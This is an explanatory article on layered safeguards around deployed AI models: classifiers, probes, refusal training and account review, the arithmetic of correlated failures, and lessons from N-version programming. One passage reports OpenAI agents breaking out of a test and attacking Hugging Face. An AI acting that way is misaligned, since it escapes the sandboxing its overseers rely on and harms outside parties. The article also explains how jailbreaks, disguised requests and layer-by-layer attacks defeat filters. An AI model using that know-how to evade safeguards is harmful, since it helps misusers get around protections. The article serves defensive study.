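# Defence in depth for deployed AI models

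## The safeguards around a deployed model

Defence in depth means protecting something with several safeguards, one behind another, because any of them may fail. Developers of large AI models use it against misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or with breaking into other people's computers. A *safeguard* is a component meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse of a model. It is called a *layer* when considered as one of several, and a *stack* is all the layers running together around one model. Developers don't expect any single layer to stop everyone who tries to misuse the model, but they expect the stack to stop most of them.

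Such stacks surround hosted models, which run on the developer's own machines and which customers reach through an app or a programming interface (API). Every request and answer passes through those machines, so the developer can inspect both and can cut a customer off. Most of this is impossible with a model that anyone may download, because the user can run it without the surrounding checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarises one stack, which has nearly every kind of layer and surrounds the model that the company began to release that September. The company has not published a fuller version because some of the details would help attackers.

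### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a developer has forbidden one harmless thing, the recipe for a certain lemon cake, but allows baking in general. A user logs in and asks for the recipe.

The first layer is the user's account, which applies before the user types anything. It ties requests to a person or a company, and what the developer knows about the account can determine how strict the later layers are. OpenAI runs trusted access programmes that give vetted biologists and security researchers help that the general public does not get. A vetted biologist might therefore get an answer that an anonymous user sending the same request would not. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of requests. Monitoring continues for verified users, and the most dangerous kinds of help stay blocked for them too.

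The next safeguard checks the input, usually with a *guard classifier*, a separate model that labels a request, a response or both as harmful or harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic made theirs by further training a language model on synthetic examples, which they generated from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The permitted examples matter because a classifier trained only on restricted content might well flag harmless questions that share a detail with it.

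If the request gets past the input check, it reaches the model, which may decline because of *refusal training*, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. Unlike the other layers, this one is not a separate system, since the same network that could write out the recipe produces the refusal. OpenAI trains Astra on a mixture of real and synthetic requests, including some designed to trick it. For biology, it keeps refusal training separate from classifier training, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to miss the same harmful requests.

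Suppose the model starts to answer all the same. As it works through the text it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, its activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads this internal state instead of the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the simplest form:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products and b. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. A single unusual token could raise the score, so during training Cunningham and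 colleagues average the score over a window of consecutive tokens.

When OpenAI's Astra stack detects a suspicious pattern of activations, it pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, generation stops. Otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI pauses text this way only for higher-risk uses. Because activation patterns differ between models, the company has to train and tune the classifiers that detect them afresh for each model.

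Chat models send their answers piece by piece, so the output check has to judge an answer before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The stream stops when the classifier's score passes a set threshold. If lemon cake recipes were prohibited, a first sentence about the cake's history would score low, and the score would rise as quantities and oven times began to appear. Text that has already reached the user's screen stays there, so a late prediction is less useful than an early one.

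Some answers look innocent until one sees the question. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the separate input and output checks with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the request. The Astra stack has a check that spans the conversation too. A fast classifier determines only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity at all. What it flags goes to a slower model, which sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. (This is a *cascade*, in which a cheap check decides which requests a costlier one examines.)

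The remaining layers operate after the model has answered or refused, and over a longer period. Someone might never ask for a prohibited recipe outright, but collect answers that amount to it over a month and from two accounts, with none of the answers objectionable alone. OpenAI lists this possibility among the threats it plans for, and it is the reason to review patterns across many requests. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and in certain cases to a human reviewer. A business that builds its own product on the API can attach an identifier to each of its customers, which allows action against one person without penalizing the product's other users.

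The last layer is the operator's response. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that its owner apply for trusted access, remove its access to biological or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. The company acknowledges that these measures are imprecise, because requests from someone defending a computer network can look much like requests from someone attacking one. The operator can also fix the safeguards when a new weakness is discovered.

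### Preventing, detecting and limiting

These layers do different jobs. Engineers have long made this distinction, for example in fire protection at nuclear plants. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls for measures that prevent fires, measures that detect them, and a layout of fire zones that limits what a fire can destroy.

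When they work, identity checks and refusal training prevent the model from producing a harmful answer. Classifiers, probes and account reviews detect misuse. Bans and restrictions limit the damage, as does stopping an answer partway through.

A detector's role depends on what its alarm triggers, so safeguards are harder to sort than they seem. A probe that only writes to a log does not affect the current request, though it may help a reviewer later. If the same probe is connected to a switch that halts the answer, it becomes a preventive safeguard. A list of a model's safeguards is therefore little guide to its protection unless it also states which alarms stop an answer, which trigger another check, and which are left for a person to review.

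Limiting layers are easy to undervalue because they act only after something has gone wrong. Their value depends on how much help a misuser needs. OpenAI worries less about a single biological answer slipping past one layer because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, banning a user after the third answer would stop them from getting the thirtieth. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a hypothesis about attackers, and it is a much weaker argument where one answer is enough to cause the harm.

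### The veto rule and two kinds of error

Several checks form a stack only if a rule combines their results. Under the *veto rule*, any layer that flags a request blocks it, whatever the other layers' results. The system that Sharma and colleagues describe follows this rule. The input classifier can block the request, the model can refuse it, and the output classifier can stop the answer.

A developer could also take a majority vote, or combine several scores into one, as Cunningham and colleagues do with a probe and a separate classifier. The combined score still acts as a single layer. An alarm can also trigger a closer check instead of blocking directly, as alarms from the fast classifier and the probe do in the Astra stack. The later check can then block.

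Any layer can miss a harmful request, as when the user gets the forbidden recipe, or wrongly flag a legitimate one, as when a student gets a warning for asking why lemon juice curdles milk. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, and its *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the layer flags a request. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Sharma and colleagues treat a low false positive rate as a condition of using a safeguard, along with modest cost and little delay, because a model that keeps frustrating its ordinary users is not viable as a product.

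Under the veto rule, a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. The share of harmful requests that get through is the *joint miss rate*. Adding a layer with a veto, while leaving the others unchanged, cannot raise this rate on a given set of requests, but it won't lower the rate if the new layer misses every harmful request that already gets through. Legitimate requests must also pass every layer, so the new layer can never reduce the number of legitimate users who are turned away, and may increase it.

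### Jailbreaks and the people who use them

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The term is used both for inputs that defeat one layer of safeguards and for inputs that defeat all of them, which matters when reading test results. When OpenAI reports on jailbreaks of "the main model", for example, it means prompts that defeat refusal training, and it tests them with the production safeguards switched off. Those tests don't show whether the same prompts would defeat the full set of safeguards.

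Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A *universal jailbreak* is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues make preventing these their main goal because of how much they would help people without training. An untrained person attempting a difficult scientific process needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak would in effect give them a model without safeguards. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

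An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the safeguards it meets. A fixed list of known tricks is still a meaningful test, but an easier one, because a developer can collect the tricks and train against them. OpenAI tests with both, and its adaptive attackers probe the model and adjust to its responses over several turns. Cunningham and colleagues remark that attackers tend to develop new methods against defences that used to work.

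### Where the idea comes from

Defence in depth is a military term. A commander who puts everything into one front line loses the battle when that line breaks. Defence in depth places further positions behind the first and accepts that the enemy will take some ground. As the attackers advance, their supply lines stretch and they lose momentum, and the defender gains time to bring up reserves. That time is useless without a force that can counter-attack. The Soviet army used defence in depth at Kursk in 1943.

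According to Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), nuclear engineers adopted the concept in the 1960s and early 1970s and changed it considerably. In the IAEA report's version, four physical barriers separate the radioactive material from the environment, and five levels of protection keep those barriers intact. The levels are, in order, careful design, systems that catch abnormal operation, systems that control an accident, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. If one level fails, the next comes into play. The report calls the independence of the levels "a key element" and pays special attention to hazards such as fire and earthquakes, which could cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time. It also states that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

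All this concerns accidents, but the nuclear industry also has to deal with intruders. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, the barriers around a site all serve to detect or delay and depend on somebody responding, so they are not independent layers. This is much closer to the original military form of defence in depth.

The image that AI developers borrow most readily is the Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how the psychologist James Reason developed it over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. In the best-known version, which Reason wrote for doctors in *Human error* (2000), each defence is a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows when the holes in many slices "momentarily line up". Some holes come from slips by the people on the spot. Others, which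 Reason calls latent conditions, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and may go unnoticed for years. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, adds that in hospitals the holes line up more often than they would if they were independent.

The Swiss cheese image is appealing but hard to interpret. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) questioned 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them health care quality professionals. Of these, 76 agreed that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but only 27 said the same of adding a slice, and only 14 recognised that a procedure that reduces the consequences of an error also counts as a slice.

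Sharma and colleagues invoke the Swiss cheese model by name for their classifiers, and it fits as a picture of imperfect layers covering for one another. But it treats failures as lining up by chance, and Perneger points out that it directs attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". In a hospital, a surgeon's slip may happen to coincide with a tired nurse and a mislabelled X-ray. Somebody who wants a forbidden recipe from an AI model searches for weaknesses, can try again after every refusal, and can learn from each one. Latent holes suit this attacker best because they stay where they are. The accidents Reason describes need holes to align momentarily, but an attacker who finds a lasting alignment can use it again or pass it on.

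## The case for stacking imperfect safeguards

People who favour stacking safeguards generally start by accepting that a determined attacker can find a weakness in any single one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model of AI safety", the attempt to find and rely on one extremely dependable technique. It argues for defence in depth because no known technique is dependable enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts. They write that because individual safeguards have limits, defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes.

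That one safeguard is not enough doesn't show that three would be. The simplest argument that they would is a piece of arithmetic.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose that a stack has three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests, and that 1,000 harmful requests arrive. The first layer lets 100 of them through. If the second misses 10% of those, 10 remain, and if the third misses 10% of those, one remains. The joint miss rate is

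0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. To do as well with a single layer, the developer would have to cut its misses a hundredfold. A developer who can build only mediocre layers can therefore still hope for an excellent stack.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a request's chance of passing one layer is the same whichever other layers it has passed. Each layer's 10% miss rate is an average over all harmful requests, but the second layer makes a difference only to the 100 that the first one missed, and those may be unusually hard to recognise. If all three layers miss the same 100 requests, the second and third add nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

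Supporters of defence in depth say the layers should be at least partly independent. Bengio and colleagues define it as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". Layers overlap when they guard against the same harm and are independent when they don't fail together, so they can be both. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also calls for independent and redundant layers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for models that predict how an environment will change, asks only for partial independence. It recommends safeguards that use partly different observations and models and are not all under the same authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat every layer.

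Protection against infectious disease is the usual illustration. Bengio and colleagues point out that vaccines, masks and hand-washing together substantially reduce the risk of infection, although none of them is fully effective. This is a good example because the measures work in different ways, so a badly fitting mask does not make a vaccine less effective.

The same report counts controls outside the AI system as layers, such as controls on the reagents that a biological attack would require. A supplier who checks a reagent order never sees the prompt, so wording that fools the model doesn't help fool the supplier. This makes the two safeguards close to independent. Two classifiers that read the same text are less clearly independent, and most of the layers around a model read the same conversation in some form.

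Several other arguments for stacking safeguards work even when the layers aren't fully independent and share some weaknesses, though none gives a figure as striking as 0.1%.

### One request against every layer

Under the veto rule, an attacker has to get the same request past every layer. The request must pass the input check, get the model to comply, keep the probe's score low, and produce an answer that the output check accepts. In the lemon cake example, a user might disguise the request well enough to pass the input check. But the request must still be clear enough for the model to write a cake recipe, and that recipe must be disguised well enough to pass the output check.

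An attacker must get past every layer, and the disguise that works best on one may work poorly on the next. The requests that pass every layer are always a subset of those that pass any particular one. If the layers share many weaknesses, that subset will be large, but it may still be considerably smaller than the set that passes a single layer.

There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its activation probe and external classifier as complementary because each catches attacks that the other misses. It also argues that manipulating a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker than manipulating what the model writes. If so, someone who finds wording that gets past the external classifier would still have to do most of the work of beating the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that combining the two made the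 system more robust while reducing the computation it needed.

The same research also shows that more layers do not always give more protection. When Anthropic replaced its separate input and output checks with the single classifier that reads the whole exchange, the number of successful attacks in *red-teaming* (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure them) fell by more than half. The single classifier did better because it could assess the input and output together. The argument from simultaneous demands therefore supports using layers that are hard for an attacker to satisfy together, and a developer can sometimes make this harder by merging layers than by adding them.

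An attacker who gets past every layer may also get a worse answer. The attacker may need the model to disguise a harmful answer to get it past an output check, and the model then has to handle the disguise as well as the problem. Anthropic found that some evasion methods substantially lowered the model's score on a test of scientific knowledge. This matters most to untrained users, who cannot correct the model's mistakes. But the loss varied between methods, which Anthropic takes as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

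### Repairing one layer at a time

A stack is also easier to repair than a single safeguard. A guard classifier is a separate model, so the developer can retrain it without changing the model that customers use. Refusal training is slower to alter, but there are shortcuts. When Anthropic's monitoring finds harmful answers, the company can change the reward models that score the main model's answers during training, or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives along with the user's text. Adjusting the prompt requires no training.

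While a developer repairs one safeguard, the others keep working. A developer with only one safeguard would have to choose between running the model with the flaw and taking it offline.

One layer can also help developers improve another. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and a layer that detects misuse can provide some. In its safeguards plan of May 2025, Anthropic pairs classifiers that block harmful exchanges in real time with more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks offline. The offline classifiers flag answers too late to stop them, but they can find jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers miss. The company can then use these to train the next version.

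Outside testers do similar work before release. Anthropic had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, test several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Because the classifier was a separate component, Anthropic could apply the testers' findings directly to its next version.

Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse in which attackers consistently find new methods against the newest models, so repairs may never finish. Developers can respond faster if they can repair each layer separately. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly attackers find the next hole and how much they can do with it before the developer fixes it.

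### Defects that nobody has found

A layer's measured miss rate describes how it performs against the attacks in the test, but is weak evidence of how it will perform against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* therefore presents extra layers as a buffer against uncertainty and concludes that a developer should not rely on any single layer alone, however robust it appears.

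An invented example shows why this consideration can matter more than the measured rates. Suppose that a filter misses only 0.1% of harmful requests in testing, but that there is a 1 in 20 chance that it has an undiscovered defect which lets everything through. Averaging over the two possibilities, the developer should expect a miss rate of

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the possible defect. If the developer improves the filter tenfold on the known attacks, the expected rate falls only to about 5.0%. If the developer instead adds a second layer that misses 20% of whatever gets past the first, the expected rate falls to about 1%, even though the second layer looks far worse than the first in testing.

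This argument doesn't require the layers to be fully independent. The second layer may share many of the first one's ordinary misses, but it must not share the defect. The developer cannot check directly whether two layers share a defect that nobody has discovered, so the best available guide is whether they work in different ways.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. No person was misusing the agents, but the defences would have been flawed in the same way if someone had been. After the attack, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means confining a model to a closed-off environment. It now also monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where it runs them, including every internal use that involves tools.

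### Making misuse slow and expensive

The remaining argument is that most would-be misusers have limited time and skill, so a safeguard that an expert could eventually defeat may still stop them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes this view of attacks that plant instructions in material its Gemini models will read. The company told IT Brief New Zealand in May 2025 that no model is completely immune, and that it therefore aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex".

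Suppose an attacker sends one unrelated attempt after another, and the developer bans the account after 50 of them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the attacker will almost certainly succeed before the ban. Three independent layers that each let through 10% of attempts would together let through 0.1%, which gives the attacker about a 5% chance. If the layers share enough weaknesses to let through 1% of attempts, ten times the rate under independence, the attacker's chance is about 40%. That is still high, but far below near certainty, so layers that are far from independent can still give the developer time to notice an attacker and respond.

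The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and one who already has a working jailbreak may need only one attempt.

Anthropic has built the attacker's costs into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

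- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The company adds the scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. On the last question, a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find can score zero, while one that is already public gets the full score.

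The months of work deter attackers, but only until somebody publishes the result. After that, an attacker with no particular skill can copy it. Deterrence also depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak the lowest level, whatever its other scores, if it adds nothing to those tools. By the same reasoning, a stack of safeguards prevents very little if it only makes it harder to get help that those tools already provide.

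Other evidence is less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites signs that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Its example is an attacker who corrupts a model's training data with as few as 250 documents, which is a different kind of attack from a customer typing prompts. The report also finds that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. Having to make ten attempts is not much of a deterrent, so the argument from cost applies mainly to less able attackers.

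### What supporters commit themselves to

The large developers all endorse the principle, in somewhat different terms. In its November statement, OpenAI describes multiple layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one layer fails, the company expects the others to help prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff so they can intervene. It also commits to evaluating, at each stage from research to public release, whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and who can use it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

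That statement is mostly about what models might do on their own, but OpenAI applies the same principle to human misuse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, the company said in December 2025 that it was taking a "defense-in-depth approach" to the cyber risks of its future models. The approach combines access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on what can leave its systems, and monitoring.

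Anthropic calls the classifiers protecting its Claude Fable 5 model "one piece in a broader set of safeguards", and names access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as additional layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to technical safety and explicitly invokes defence in depth against misuse.

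These are commitments to have several layers and, in OpenAI's case, to judge them together. This is much weaker than promising that only one harmful request in a thousand will get through. Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious, saying that layering flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection" while noting that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

Perhaps the most persuasive supporters of stacking safeguards are people who have broken a stack. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built one with an input filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that it gave significant protection against conventional attacks but often failed against an attack designed to defeat its layers one after another. They still call defence in depth "valuable" and "a sound principle", and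 attribute the weaknesses to how developers implement it. FAR.AI sells no chatbot that depends on the principle, and it had just published evidence that sceptics could use.

### What the view predicts

If the case for stacking is right, adding a layer should lower the stack's attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain harmful help from the protected model). To test this, two groups of equally able attackers can be given equal time, one against the stack with the new layer and the other against the stack without it. Both groups may adapt. The group facing the extra layer should succeed less often, or at least take longer and get worse answers. A fixed list of requests would be too easy a test, because adding a layer with a veto can never let more of them through.

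Early results are consistent with this prediction. Anthropic reports that adding its first input and output classifiers to a model that already had refusal training cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have beaten the model by itself. This doesn't show that the two safeguards fail independently, because we would also need to know how often the classifiers miss attacks that the model refuses. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack the system also found one universal jailbreak.

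The newer system, which combines a probe with an external classifier, has resisted attacks better. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model would give. This is encouraging for the stack as a whole, but doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

The size of a layer's effect matters as well as its direction. If layers failed independently, adding one that misses 10% of harmful requests would cut the attack success rate to a tenth. If it cut the rate only to a half, the layer would still be worth adding, provided it was inexpensive to run and turned away few legitimate users, but the success rate would be five times what independence predicts. If attackers who had time to adapt succeeded as often as before, the layer would add expense and turn away some legitimate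 users with no benefit.

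## The case for doubting the multiplication

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, together they let through only 0.1%. If they miss the same requests more often than chance would predict, they have *correlated failures*, and the joint miss rate is higher. People who doubt the value of stacking safeguards around AI models expect such failures. Much of their argument dates from the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors more dependable by running several versions of a program at once, but found that the versions failed together.

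### Two layers that miss together

Suppose two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ check the same harmful requests. For each request, a layer's value is 1 if it misses the request and 0 if it catches it. The product of the two values is 1 only when both layers miss, so the average product over all the requests is the joint miss rate. If the layers failed independently, the joint miss rate would equal p₁p₂. The joint miss rate minus p₁p₂ is the covariance, which is positive when the layers tend to miss the same requests.

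The size of a covariance depends on how often the layers miss anything at all, which makes it hard to interpret. Statisticians get round this by dividing it by the standard deviation of each layer's record, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a record of ones and zeros with average p. The result is the correlation, ρ. Rearranging its definition gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to the safeguards around language models. The first term is the figure that multiplication gives. The second is the increase due to safeguards failing together, where ρ measures how closely their misses coincide and the square root converts that into a share of requests.

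For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0, the joint miss rate is 1%, as multiplication predicts. If ρ is 0.5, it is

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

or 5.5%. If ρ is 1, both layers miss exactly the same requests, the rate stays at 10% and the second layer is useless. So a correlation of 0.5 halves the second layer's benefit, from 9 percentage points to 4.5, and lets through five and a half times as many harmful requests as the developer would have predicted by multiplying.

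When one layer is much stronger than the other, a low correlation between their misses does not mean that the layers are nearly independent. Suppose one layer misses 1% of requests and another misses 40%, including everything the first one misses. The weaker layer adds nothing to the stack, but the correlation is only about 0.12, because the weaker layer also misses many requests that the stronger one catches.

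The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that real stacks run their layers in sequence, so a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one evaluates.

### How many layers a stack is worth

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent layers would have done the same job. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines this *effective number of layers* as

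n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The logarithms are there because n independent layers that each miss a share g would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives the formula.

Two 10% layers with a correlation of 0.5 come to

ln(0.055) / ln(0.1) ≈ 1.26

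so the developer runs two layers and gets the protection of about one and a quarter. This is not an extreme case. Yang found that two language models judging the actions of AI agents, each of which missed 10.5% of the actions it should have blocked, jointly missed 5.2%, where multiplication predicts 1.1%.

How to interpret the effective number depends on how evenly matched the layers are. If two equally good layers miss exactly the same requests, the effective number is 1, so a value of 1.67 would mean that the second layer helps. But for the layers that miss 1% and 40%, the effective number is about 1.67 even though the second layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports a minimum value beside each result.

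### Requests that are hard for every layer

Some causes of correlated failure are easy to see. Burglar alarms that share a power supply all fail when the power does, and two classifiers trained on the same examples may well learn the same mistakes. A developer can look for such causes and remove them. The doubters make the more troubling point that layers with nothing in common can still fail together, because some requests are harder to recognise than others.

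Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests arrive, 900 easy to recognise and 100 hard. Each of two layers misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, so it lets through 18 easy requests and 82 hard ones, which is 10% of the total. Suppose also that the layers are independent on any given request, so that learning that one layer missed it does not change the chance that the other will miss it too.

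It is tempting to conclude that the joint miss rate is 1%. But of the 100 requests that reach the second layer, 82 are hard, and it misses about 67 of those. It catches nearly all of the 18 easy ones. In full, the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068

or 6.8%, nearly seven times the prediction. The correlation is 0.64 and the effective number of layers is 1.17, although neither layer has any influence on the other. The first layer has removed the easy requests and left the second with the hard ones.

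Adding more layers of the same kind reduces the joint miss rate slowly. A third layer brings it to 5.5%, where multiplication would give 0.1%. The developer would need twelve layers to get below the 1% that two independent layers would have achieved.

These rates apply to a fixed mixture of nine easy requests for every hard one. An attacker has no reason to keep to that mixture. Someone who has worked out which requests are hard, and sends only those, gets past both layers 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 67% of the time, even though the developer's tests would still show a 10% miss rate for each layer.

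The correlation alone is not enough to predict how much a third layer would add. In another set of requests, 6.6% might get past every layer every time, while each layer misses about 3.6% of the rest. Each layer would still miss 10% overall, and the correlation between any two would still be 0.64, but no number of extra layers could bring the joint miss rate below 6.6%.

### Programs written apart that failed together

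The model behind this example comes from two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who were studying *N-version programming*. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. The technique was meant to make failures independent, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* showed that they generally would not be, even if the teams had no contact.

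They described each input x by a number θ(x), the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out in their review of the field, gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

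Multiplication predicts the term (average of θ)². The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only under that condition, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely to hold in most applications. In the example of the 1,000 requests, the variance is 0.0576, which accounts for the whole gap between 1% and 6.8%.

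Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that do not affect each other but are tossed under the same conditions. Under some conditions each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under others a 60% chance. If someone chooses the conditions at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that multiplying would give.

A difference of one percentage point is large when the failure rates are tiny. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, with difficulty varying across inputs in a way they thought realistic. An engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would calculate that a majority vote among five versions brings the failure rate below one in a billion, when it would actually take seventeen.

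With majority voting, adding versions also makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. The veto rule avoids this problem.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several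 million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. Given their failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases if the failures had been independent. They failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson could not attribute the shared failures to one university's teaching, because programs from both universities failed on the same inputs.

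Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the corner point can be at the end or in the middle. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found most difficult and got "surprisingly similar" answers.

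Knight and Leveson say that their result applies to one small problem, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the study, mostly for how the students had developed and tested their programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had also rejected independence. They added that programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults, and that some of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. A developer who inspects two layers of AI safeguards and sees that they work differently therefore cannot infer that they will miss different requests.

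Multiplication remains tempting because it saves so much testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, an engineer who wants 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands must see about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in a million, the number rises to about 4.6 million. If the engineer could assume that two components fail independently, they could test each on about 4,600 demands and claim a failure rate of one in a million for the pair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

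### Making difficulty differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on the same inputs being difficult for both versions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that must use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between the two patterns. This covariance can be negative, so two versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

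Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard for layer A and a different 10% are hard for layer B. As before, each layer misses 82% of its own hard requests and 2% of everything else, so each still misses 10% overall. The joint miss rate falls to about 0.4%, well below the 1% given by multiplying the two miss rates. An attacker who picks the most promising requests gets through 0.82 × 0.02 ≈ 1.6% of the time, compared with 67% when the same requests were hard for both layers.

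Most of this work concerned accidents. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied it to attacks on computer systems in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They first answered the objection that probability does not apply to deliberate attacks. They argued that it is the right way to handle the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker will do and when he will succeed, even if the attacker knows what he is doing.

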